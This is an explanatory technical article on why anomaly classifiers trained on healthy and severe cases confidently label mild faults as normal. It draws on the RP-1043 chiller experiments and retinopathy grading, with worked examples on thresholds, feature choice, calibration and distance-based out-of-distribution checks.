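# Why classifiers trained on normal and severe cases label intermediate cases as normal

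## Severity scales, alarm thresholds and missing intermediate cases

Anomaly detection uses measurements to tell whether a machine has a fault or a patient has a disease. One common method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into classes. Most faults and diseases develop gradually, but the labelled examples often include only healthy cases and unmistakably severe ones. A classifier trained on these examples can separate healthy from severe cases almost perfectly and still label mild and moderate cases as normal, often with high confidence.

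### A chiller with faults at four strengths

A chiller cools the water for a large building's air conditioning. In project RP-1043, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, sponsored laboratory tests at Purdue University in which engineers deliberately introduced faults into a 90-ton water-cooled chiller (about 316 kW of cooling). In *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) used six of these faults: too little water through the condenser, too little water through the evaporator, a refrigerant leak, too much refrigerant, a fouled condenser, and a foreign gas in the refrigerant. They left out excess oil and a faulty expansion valve because an earlier review had found limitations in the recordings of those two faults.

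The engineers induced each of the six faults at four severity levels, from SL1, the slightest, to SL4, the worst. SL0 is the healthy machine. An intermediate case is a real fault or disease whose severity lies between normal and the severe cases in the training data. Researchers also call such cases "incipient" or "intermediate-severity".

The engineers imitated a refrigerant leak by running the chiller with less than its full charge. Bendapudi and Braun (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Mechanistic, Dynamic Model*, put the full charge at 124.7 kg, so a 20% loss left 99.76 kg and the worst level, a 40% loss, left about 75 kg. Jin and colleagues give the full charge as 300 pounds (136 kg), and their text swaps the procedures for the leak and the overcharge, but the project's own report makes clear that a leak means a reduced charge. For the other faults, the engineers cut the water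 flow, plugged some of the condenser's 164 tubes or let in nitrogen. At each level, they ran the chiller through 27 combinations of cooling load, condenser-water temperature and set point. One run through all 27 took a little over 14 hours, with readings every ten seconds.

A refrigerant leak may barely change some of the readings. One of the sixteen measurements that Jin and colleagues gave their classifiers is subcooling, which is how many degrees colder the liquid refrigerant leaving the condenser is than its condensing temperature. A leak should lower it. But in Bendapudi and Braun's table, removing a fifth of the refrigerant changed subcooling by less than 1 °C in 23 of the 27 rows, and raised it in 16 of them. Adding a fifth too much refrigerant changed it by 2.3 to 5.7 °C at the first eight operating conditions. A severity level describes the change made to the machine, and equal percentage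 changes need not affect the readings equally.

Jin and colleagues also reduced the sixteen measurements to two dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most. On the plots, readings moved away from the healthy cluster as a fault grew worse, but SL1 readings often lay closer to the healthy ones than to the SL4 readings of the same fault. The leak, overcharge and fouling readings lay nearer to normal than those for the flow faults and nitrogen. Reducing sixteen dimensions to two can distort distances, so the plots are more an illustration than a measurement. However, Comstock, Braun and Groll found in *The sensitivity of chiller performance to common faults* that every fault they simulated was significant at the levels they introduced, and they thought a detector with fairly cheap sensors should be able to find them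 all.

Doctors also use a five-level scale to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from none (SL0) through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative (SL4). Researchers choose where "normal" ends on such a scale. In his dissertation, *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning*, Jin (2020) counts SL1 on the chiller as a fault but puts mild retinopathy in the negative class because it does not call for a referral. Researchers also choose which levels count as intermediate. Jin's dissertation treats SL1 and SL2 as incipient and SL3 and SL4 as severe, while Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*, trained on SL0 and SL4 and treated the three levels between them as intermediate. A detection rate for "early faults" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which levels it covers.

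### Anomaly scores and alarm thresholds

A detector gives each input x an anomaly score s(x), which is higher the more likely the input is to be faulty or diseased. For a two-class classifier, the score is usually the probability it assigns to the faulty class. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds the alarm threshold τ.

- False-alarm rate = P(s(x) > τ, given that x is normal)
- Detection rate = P(s(x) > τ, given that x is faulty or diseased)

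The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Some invented counts for a leak detector:

| True state | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (SL0) | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Mild leak (SL1) | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Severe leak (SL4) | 99 | 1 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate here is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Someone who tested only on severe leaks would report a detection rate of 99%. The detection rate is 20% for mild leaks and 59.5% (119 in 200) for all leaks together.

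Research papers usually report false alarms and misses as "false positive" and "false negative" rates, so a reader has to check which class counts as positive. Jin and colleagues (2019) use "positive" for healthy data. Jin and colleagues (2020) use it for faults, but once call a missed fault a false positive, evidently by mistake.

A common threshold is 0.5, which with two classes means choosing the more probable one. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, consider it a fair choice where most scores lie close to 0 or 1, but it gives the engineer no control over the false-alarm rate. With more than two classes, choosing the most probable class can also miss a fault when the probability is divided among several fault classes. Suppose that a classifier with seven classes, normal and the six chiller faults, gives 30% to normal and just under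 12% to each fault. It labels the case normal, even though the faults together have a probability of 70%.

The other common method sets the threshold using the scores of normal cases. The engineer picks a tolerable false alarm rate, say 1%, and puts the threshold at the score that ten out of 1,000 normal cases exceed. Radar engineers call this constant false alarm rate detection. If nearly all normal cases score below 0.02, the threshold may come out at 0.05. A mild leak with a score of 0.1 then raises an alarm, which it would not do with a threshold of 0.5.

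### Ensembles, normal-only detectors and unfamiliar inputs

Much of the research compares single classifiers with ensembles and normal-only detectors. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models for the same task, for instance by averaging them. A normal-only detector is trained on normal data alone and flags whatever departs from it. One example is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on healthy readings, it tends to reproduce faulty ones badly. A normal-only detector needs no examples of faults, but without them it cannot distinguish a leak from a fouled condenser.

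An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A photograph of a dog is far out of distribution for a classifier of retina images because it resembles none of the training classes. A mild leak is a near-distribution input for a classifier trained only on SL0 and SL4, because it closely resembles the healthy class even though the training data included no examples of it. Jin regards incipient cases as a special type of data closely connected to the training distribution, and speculates that normal and severe examples already contain some of the information needed to detect them.

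"In-distribution" is easy to misread because some people use it for inputs that resemble the training data and others for inputs that are normal. The two meanings are nearly the same for a detector trained only on normal data, but they differ for one trained on both normal and severe cases. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the in-distribution test set contains SL0 and SL4, so a chiller that has lost 40% of its refrigerant counts as in-distribution. Their out-of-distribution test set contains SL1 to SL3 and also some healthy readings from conditions that the training data did not cover. Only the first meaning, resemblance to the training data, allows a severe fault to be in-distribution and a healthy reading to be out-of-distribution.

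### Why training sets lack the middle

RP-1043 does contain the middle levels, and this is what makes it useful for tests: Jin and colleagues could withhold SL1 to SL3 from training and then see what a classifier did with them. Most engineers have no such choice. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems*, which describes a large public collection of recordings from heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment, <br>

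calls labelled data of this kind extremely hard to come by. *FrostByte Description*, the guide to a set of refrigeration recordings from 2018 and 2019, names RP-1043 as the only public source in its area until then.

Each extra severity level adds another run for every fault. Mukhopadhyay (2024) counts seven fault conditions at four levels in RP-1043, which at 14 hours a run takes roughly 400 hours on a single machine. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* covers its wider range of severities partly through simulation. Jin and colleagues think it is technically infeasible to record all fault types at all severities for a system as complex as a chiller. An engineer who can record only one level per fault has good reason to pick a severe one, because the signal is clear and the label is hard to dispute.

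Mild faults tend to go unnoticed in ordinary operation. Milesi-Ferretti observes in *Performance Evaluation of a Reciprocating Chiller Using Experimental Data and Model Predictions* that gradual faults can have a small effect on comfort but a large one on energy consumption and equipment life. The machine's controls help to hide these faults. On the RP-1043 chiller, a controller adjusts the vanes at the compressor inlet to hold the outgoing water at a set temperature, so a slightly faulty machine can still deliver water as cold as before, and the occupants have no reason to complain. By the time somebody finds a leak, months of earlier readings may have been archived as normal. A training set drawn from that archive would have no examples labelled as mild faults, and some of its normal examples would actually be mild faults.

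Human judgement can remove more intermediate cases from a dataset. The engineers set the chiller's severity levels by weighing refrigerant or measuring flow, which didn't require judgement. When people grade images, however, two experts may disagree about which side of the line a borderline case falls on, and whoever assembles the dataset may drop it to keep the labels clean. Each dropped case makes the remaining classes look easier to separate than they are in practice.

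Jin and colleagues (2020) considered the extreme case, in which an engineer has only SL0 and SL4 data. They warned that a classifier could do very well on those two levels and still label most SL1 faults as normal, and their tests on the chiller found such misses. *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2019) had already grouped incipient faults with entirely unknown ones as out-of-distribution examples. Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias.

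A miss at this stage is serious because early faults are the ones a repair can still contain. Jin divides a system's decline into normal degradation, a transition, accelerated degradation and failure, and places incipient faults at the transition, where prompt maintenance can prevent further damage. An undetected chiller fault wastes energy and leads to more expensive repairs. Early treatment of retinopathy can usually prevent blindness, so a miss puts the patient's sight at risk. Misses are also harder to correct than false alarms. In the screening scheme Jin describes, a human reviewer checks every alarm and can dismiss false ones, but nobody rechecks cases the detector labels normal.

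## Why an intermediate case can receive a confident normal label

A classifier trained on normal and severe cases can miss a mild fault for two reasons. It may rely on the right measurements but report a fault only at readings that mild faults seldom reach, which is a misplaced threshold. Or it may rely on measurements that severe faults change and mild faults don't, which is a wrong choice of features. An engineer can correct a misplaced threshold without retraining the classifier, but changing the threshold can't fix a wrong choice of features. Two examples with invented numbers show how each failure arises.

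### A misplaced threshold

Suppose that a detector has a single measurement x. Healthy readings follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readings from severe faults follow N(10,1), and the training set contains equal numbers of both. The odds of "severe" against "normal" are then the height of the severe curve at x divided by the height of the healthy curve at x. The logarithm of these odds is

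log-odds = x²/2 − (x − 10)²/2 = 10x − 50

Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The two classes are equally probable at x = 5, where the log-odds are zero.

Now a mild fault produces a reading of 3. The log-odds are −20, so the probability of the severe class is about 2 in a billion. Yet only about one healthy reading in 740 is that high. The severe class's probability is tiny because a reading of 3 would be far more unusual for a severe fault, whose average is seven standard deviations away.

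The figure of 2 in a billion is correct only if every machine is either healthy or severely faulty. If there are also mild faults whose readings follow N(3,1) and are a hundred times rarer than healthy readings, a reading of 3 has a 47% chance of coming from a fault.

With the boundary at 5, the detector catches about 2% of these mild faults. Its false-alarm rate is only about 3 in ten million, far lower than most engineers would need. Lowering the boundary to x = 2.33, with the same measurement and trained classifier, catches about 75% of the mild faults and raises the false-alarm rate to 1%.

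The better threshold, a reading of 2.33, corresponds to a severe-class probability of about 2 in a trillion, which looks implausibly low as a cutoff. Lowering the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 would move the boundary only from a reading of 5 to 4.54 and catch 6% of mild faults. Even a threshold of one in a million would catch only 27%.

If the severe class has mean μ, both classes have variance σ², and a share π of the training examples are severe, the general formula is

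log-odds = (μ/σ²)(x − μ/2) + ln(π/(1 − π))

With equal shares and unit variance, the boundary lies at μ/2, halfway between the classes, so a mild fault with reading m is more likely to be labelled normal than severe when μ exceeds 2m. Beyond that point, the log-odds fall at an increasing rate as μ grows, so training on more severe faults makes the error more confident. The table shows this for mild faults that follow N(3,1).

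| Mean of the severe class | Boundary | Severe-class probability at x = 3 | Mild faults caught at the boundary | Mild faults caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 84% | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0003 | 16% | 75% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.000000002 | 2% | 75% |
| 12 | 6 | about 2 in 10¹⁶ | 0.1% | 75% |

The mild faults are identical in every row. Only the severe examples in the training set differ.

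Changing the proportion of severe examples in the training set has little effect when the classes are far apart. If only 1% of the examples are severe, the boundary in the original example moves from 5 to 5.46. The training set would need about 485 million severe examples for each healthy one to raise the predicted probability of severe at x = 3 to one half through proportions alone.

The spread of the severe class matters much more. Suppose severe readings have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, perhaps because they come from many machines and operating conditions. The correct severe-class probability at x = 3 is then 0.66, and the boundary at about 2.8 catches 57% of mild faults. The extreme confidence in the original example depends on the severe cases being so similar to one another. But a plain linear classifier can't fully use the wider spread, because the correct log-odds are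 no longer linear in x.

### A wrong choice of features

The example now includes a second measurement, which varies independently of the first, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Healthy readings centre on (0, 0), severe faults on (3, 10) and mild faults on (3, 0). Mild faults therefore change the first measurement as much as severe faults do, but don't affect the second.

A chiller could produce this pattern because its controller compensates for slight faults. A mild fault might change only the position of the compressor's inlet vanes. If the fault were severe, the vanes would already be fully open, so the outgoing water would also warm up.

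For the healthy and severe classes, the log-odds are

log-odds = 3x₁ + 10x₂ − 54.5

No other rule, linear or nonlinear, separates the two training classes better than this one. The rule gives the second measurement more than three times the weight of the first because severe faults change the second more. But for a mild fault, the second measurement contains only noise, which the rule multiplies by ten. The average mild fault scores only 0.86 standard deviations above the average healthy machine. At a 1% false alarm rate, the rule detects about 7% of mild faults, while the first measurement alone would detect 75%.

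Lowering this rule's threshold doesn't help much, because catching 75% of mild faults would also mean false alarms on 43% of healthy machines.

Other rules would have worked better, but they can't be identified by testing on healthy and severe cases. Each rule in the next table has a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Rule | Severe faults caught | Mild faults caught |
|---|---|---|
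| Second measurement alone | almost 100% | 1% |
| 3x₁ + 10x₂ (best for the training classes) | almost 100% | 7% |
| x₁ + x₂ | almost 100% | 42% |
| Alarm if either measurement exceeds 2.58 | almost 100% | 67% |
| First measurement alone | 75% | 75% |

The first four rules would perform almost identically on a test set of healthy and severe cases, although one of them catches 67 times as many mild faults as another. The first measurement alone would do poorly on the same test because it misses a quarter of the severe faults.

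A machine can also be far from normal and still get a normal score. The reading (10, −3) gets the same score as an average healthy machine because 3 × 10 and 10 × (−3) cancel out, even though the first measurement is ten standard deviations too high. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the same problem in image classifiers. The usual confidence score is the probability of the most probable class. For any given image, a small change to the network's internal features has a first-order effect on this score only if it has a component along one particular direction. In the vision model they examined, that left 767 of 768 dimensions in which a small change has no such effect. They studied ordinary misclassifications, not severity levels, and the argument holds only for small changes. But it explains how a network can represent the signs of a mild disease internally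 while its confidence score hardly changes.

### Confidence in the empty gap

Both examples used the exact distributions to calculate the classifier's probabilities. A real classifier must estimate these probabilities from a finite sample, and the usual training method tends to push them towards 0 and 1.

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to −ln p for each training example, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The loss shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero. If a straight boundary already separates the training classes, doubling all the weights leaves every label unchanged and lowers the loss further. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the weights of a linear classifier therefore grow without limit, while their direction settles on the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far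 as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), restating this result, explains that the late stages of training mostly increase the size of the weights while slowly turning the boundary towards that separator.

Suppose the highest healthy reading in a training sample is 3.0 and the lowest severe one is 7.0. The maximum-margin boundary is at 5, and the log-odds are k(x − 5) for some slope k that keeps growing during training. A new reading of 3 gets a severe-class probability of about 2 in a billion at k = 10 and about 4 in 10¹⁸ at k = 20. The training set is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes from longer training, not from new evidence about readings of 3. In practice, engineers often stop training early or penalise large weights, which limits the slope. The theorem covers only linear classifiers trained by gradient descent,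 and other optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

Jin and colleagues expected methods that maximize class separation, including margin-based classifiers and neural networks, to be less effective on incipient faults for a similar reason. They suggested moving the boundary towards the healthy cluster. This fully solves the problem in the one-measurement example, but with the wrong features it mostly produces false alarms.

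### Many boundaries fit the same data

The position of the boundary is also partly arbitrary. In the one-measurement example, boundaries at 4 and 6 separate the training classes equally well. On 1,000 healthy and 1,000 severe test cases, each would average 0.03 errors, so both would almost certainly make none. However, the boundary at 4 catches 16% of mild faults centred on 3, while the boundary at 6 catches 0.1%. For moderate faults centred on 5, the figures are 84% and 16%.

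*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data, and the procedure cannot choose the better ones.

One example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they can be used to estimate only this difference. Many pairs of β and D fit the early counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Like training cases from the two ends of a severity scale, the early counts determine some features of the model but not the one that matters later.

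D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models of eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which are so closely correlated that a model can use one in place of another. Each model used a different selection of variants from the correlated groups. All performed similarly on British test subjects, but their ranking on those subjects was only weakly correlated with their ranking on non-British subjects (rank correlation 0.135). D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images (75.9%, give or take 0.11 points), but this left considerable uncertainty about how each would perform on altered images.

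*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes including the variation between random seeds in statistical comparisons of medical-imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. A single good result on healthy and severe images is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained copy of the model would classify moderate ones.

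Mild faults can be missed because of underspecification or because of structural failures. In a structural failure, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification, the data themselves favour the wrong model, so identically trained models share the same defect. The boundaries that Jin and colleagues drew between SL0 and SL4 classify much of SL2 differently, but they all miss most of SL1. Disagreement among models, which a later section covers, is therefore informative only where the boundaries differ.

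### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can also settle on the wrong features because some patterns are easier to learn than others. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested simplicity bias with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the images using either half. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs between images barely changed their scores. Yet one of the same networks, when trained on just the photographs, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

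The paper also uses artificial datasets in which a feature's simplicity can be measured exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify well using that feature alone. Even when 249 complex features and one simple feature were all perfectly predictive, the networks relied only on the simple one. They remained confident when complex features contradicted it. The paper proves that training leads to this result for a small network and a stylised dataset.

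The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In one dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95%, although they could learn the complex features well when the simple one was absent. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't remove the bias.

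So if severe faults have one obvious symptom, a network may classify the whole training set using that symptom and never learn the subtler signs that appear earlier. It would then confidently label an early fault without the obvious symptom as normal. In the two-measurement example, by contrast, both features were equally simple, and the second had more weight only because severe faults changed it more. Simplicity bias could lead such a classifier to ignore the early sign altogether.

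The bias can help early detection. The proof by Shah and colleagues holds even when the simple feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the complex one. If the simple feature changes first, a network that relies on it will be better at catching mild faults.

Recent work confirms the bias but finds it less absolute. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A model costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for each label it predicts imperfectly. A complex feature becomes worthwhile when

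number of examples × bits saved per example > extra bits needed to describe the model

If a complex feature requires an extra 1,000 bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the savings equal the extra bits after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. The predicted and actual training set sizes at which a network switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

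On this account, collecting more healthy and severe cases may never solve the problem. If an obvious symptom already separates the two groups perfectly, a subtler feature doesn't improve the classification of any example, however many there are. Adding intermediate cases without the obvious symptom would make the subtler feature useful. This is an inference from the theory, since Marty and colleagues did not study severity scales. Their theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, while real networks often blend several. They suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn, which could help a network first trained on a large general collection of images.

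Shah and colleagues found networks that stayed with an inferior feature, whereas Marty and colleagues found networks that switched once they had enough data. The experiments used very different features, so an engineer can't use either one to estimate how many examples a particular detector would need.

Researchers can also alter the bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same images of digits and vehicles. It analyzed how the networks' weights evolve and treated the top ranks in that analysis as the most important features. By this method, it found networks that do use the photographs. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text. A stronger bias went with better results on some out-of-distribution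 images but less resistance to deliberately manipulated ones. It also made the models less sensitive to fine detail relative to broad patterns. This might make mild retinopathy harder to detect, since its first signs are tiny dots, but Chang and colleagues did not test retina images.

It seems safest to treat simplicity bias as a common risk whose size depends on the network and the data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites research showing that the simplicity bias of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can be strong enough to stop them learning from certain noisy datasets. It also compares Transformers with simpler networks under the same conditions.

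### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

When a classifier gives a real fault a severe-class probability of 2 in a billion, this looks like a calibration problem. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability of being faulty are faulty, and so on for other probabilities. Engineers often adjust a trained classifier's scores with a fitted curve, which is a smooth S-shape in Platt scaling and a staircase in isotonic regression.

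These methods normally preserve order, so a case that scored higher than another before the adjustment does not score lower afterwards. If the adjustment curve g is strictly increasing, the rule "alarm if g(s(x)) > g(τ)" raises the same alarms as "alarm if s(x) > τ". Recalibration therefore adds no new combinations of false-alarm rate and detection rate.

Researchers often summarise a ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that order-preserving recalibration cannot change the AUC. This is true only if the recalibration curve creates no ties. A flat curve that turns every score into 0.5 reverses no pair, but it removes the ranking. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) includes this exception.

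Rounding can create such ties. In the one-measurement example, software that stores the probability of "normal" as a single-precision number rounds it to exactly 1 for every reading below about 3.27. If the software then subtracts that probability from 1 to get an anomaly score, about 60% of mild faults and almost all healthy machines score exactly zero. Using the log-odds as the score avoids these ties.

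Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide a classifier's expected loss into three parts. The first comes from poor calibration, the second from information lost when the classifier reduces the measurements to a score, and the third from uncertainty that the measurements cannot resolve. Recalibration reduces only the first part.

In the simplest example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half a 10% chance. A classifier that gives every case 50% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the two groups apart. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the same point about language models. In its example, changing a confidence of 0.9 to the correct average of 0.8 lowers the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining error comes from giving two different kinds of answer the same score.

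Recalibration helps the constructed detector with one measurement much more than the one with two. Suppose an engineer obtains labelled mild faults and recalibrates each detector on equal numbers of healthy and mild cases. With one measurement, the score had kept all the information, so the probability of a fault at x = 3 rises from 2 in a billion to 0.99. With two measurements, even the best possible recalibration gives a reading of (3, 0) a probability of only 0.59, although the original measurements justify 0.99. Recalibration leaves the AUC for mild against healthy cases unchanged, at 0.98 with one measurement and 0.73 with two.

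Recalibrating on healthy and severe cases would not change the probabilities in either example, because they are already perfectly calibrated for that mixture. A calibration test on the same mixture would therefore show no miscalibration.

To improve the ranking, the engineer has to retrain the classifier or add other information to the score. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* notes that calibrators that use additional features can change the order of cases and sometimes improve it. Even then, some faults can't be detected reliably. If mild faults followed N(1,1) on the only available measurement, the best detector would catch just 9% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, and the engineer would need a better sensor.

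### When training on the extremes works

Training only on normal and severe cases works when mild faults shift the same features in the same direction as severe ones, and far enough to stand out from healthy variation. Suppose that a mild fault in the two-measurement example has 30% of the effect of a severe one on both measurements, so that mild faults centre on (0.9, 3) instead of (3, 0) as before. The rule 3x₁ + 10x₂ then catches 79% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. The first measurement alone, which worked much better in the earlier version, catches only 8%.

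The chance of detecting a mild fault depends on the angle θ between the shift it causes in the readings and the shift a severe fault causes. If the mild fault shifts the readings by d standard deviations, its average score is d × cos θ standard deviations above the average for healthy machines. This assumes independent measurements with equal spread and the best linear rule for the training classes. For d = 3 and 1% false alarms, the detection rate is 75% at 0°, 42% at 45°, 20% at 60° and 1% at 90°. Beyond 90°, mild faults have a lower average score than healthy machines and trigger alarms less often.

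Even with the angle at zero, the default threshold may still be far too high for the detector to benefit from the good ranking.

Evidence from the chiller is mixed on whether real faults behave this way. Its readings generally moved further from normal as a fault grew worse, but in Bendapudi and Braun's table a leak often raised subcooling instead of lowering it. A classifier that had learned to associate leaks with low subcooling would treat those readings as evidence that the chiller was healthy.

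The classifier's score also has to rise as the readings get worse, and a flexible classifier's score may not. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines prostate-cancer models for violations of monotonicity, where the predicted risk doesn't move consistently in one direction as a single measurement changes. It treats these violations as a possible result of underspecification and uses clinicians' experience to correct the models. If the training data came only from the two ends of a scale, a dip in the score between them would not increase the training error, and mild cases could receive low scores as a result.

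## How this differs from failure on inputs far from the training data

A classifier can also give a confident wrong label to an input unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a retina classifier. Both this error and a missed mild fault put a high probability on the wrong class, but they have different causes, and different checks and training data help to prevent them.

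### Why confidence can grow with distance

In the earlier example with one measurement, healthy readings centred on 0, severe ones centred on 10, and the log-odds of a severe fault were 10x − 50. If the sensor breaks and reports −40, the log-odds are −450, so the classifier labels the machine normal and gives the severe class a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹⁵. It labels a reading of 40 "severe" with similar confidence. The training data had no readings near −40 or 40, but the formula continues in a straight line beyond the data.

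Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many neural networks behave in much the same way. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network's raw output for each class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
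2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the scaled input cannot leave one and later return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the top class's output pulls away from every other class's output in proportion to α.

The confidence in the top class is therefore

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(αgᵢ + cᵢ)))

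where the sum runs over the other classes, gᵢ is the positive rate at which the top class pulls away from class i, and cᵢ is a constant. As α grows, the exponentials shrink to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The winning class depends on the direction of x, so the classifier may label a far input as normal or as severely faulty. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a classifier by dividing all its raw outputs by the same number, slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

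Failure far from the training data also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, but values in a sensor log can be far too large if, for instance, someone records a pressure in kilopascals instead of pounds per square inch, which makes the number 6.9 times larger. Hein and colleagues tested the effect on images by multiplying random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, both networks still had more than 95% confidence on over 98% of the images.

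Other classifiers can become less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes a term that shrinks with distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

### Distance and density checks

A network's confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs, so engineers often add a separate check that compares each input with the training data. The comparison usually uses the network's features, meaning the values in a hidden layer, often the last one before the output. As Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, explain, these checks assume that familiar inputs occupy a typical region of the feature space and that unfamiliar ones tend to fall farther away. The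 methods differ in how they describe the typical region:

- The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance of a feature vector z from the class is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations. The score is the distance to the nearest class.
- A nearest-neighbour check stores the training features and measures how far the new input is from the closest ones.
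- A bounding box records the lowest and highest value of each feature within a cluster of training examples. Yahiaoui and colleagues' version counts how many features of a new input fall outside these limits.

A density check fits a probability distribution to the training data and flags inputs where the density is low. If the distribution is a single Gaussian, this is equivalent to a distance check, because the logarithm of the density falls in proportion to the squared distance from the mean.

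Any of these checks would detect the broken sensor. A reading of −40 is 40 standard deviations from the healthy mean, and a reading of 40 is 30 standard deviations from the severe mean.

### Why distance checks miss intermediate cases

Suppose a detector has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on healthy machines. The squared distance from the healthy mean is the sum of the 100 squared features. For healthy machines, this sum averages 100, and an alarm threshold of 135.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

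A mild fault that shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations raises the average squared distance by 3² = 9, to 109. The squared distance of such machines has a standard deviation of about 15, so it exceeds the alarm threshold of 135.8 only 4.8% of the time. A shift of 6 triggers an alarm about half the time. A shift of 40 raises the average to 1,700, so the check almost always detects it.

The mild fault is hard to detect because the 99 unaffected features add random variation to the total. In the next table, the fault and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and only the number of features changes.

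| Features in the check | Mild faults caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

An engineer who knew which feature the fault raises could catch 75% of the faults. A distance check does no better when the fault is spread across the features. A shift of 0.3 in each of the 100 features again adds 9 to the average squared distance, so the check still catches 4.8%. Adding up the 100 features would catch 75% of those faults, because the small shifts accumulate while the noise partly cancels.

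*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a real image network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The task was to detect images from CIFAR-10, whose classes are different but similar. The CIFAR-10 images differed from the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. They resembled the CIFAR-100 images along the remaining directions, but those directions contributed so much to the total Mahalanobis distance that the AUC was only 75%.

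Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes an input's distance to a class and subtracts its distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data. Directions in which the training classes don't differ contribute about the same amount to both distances, so they cancel out. This raised the AUC to 81%, and from 83% to 100% in a simulation with only one informative dimension.

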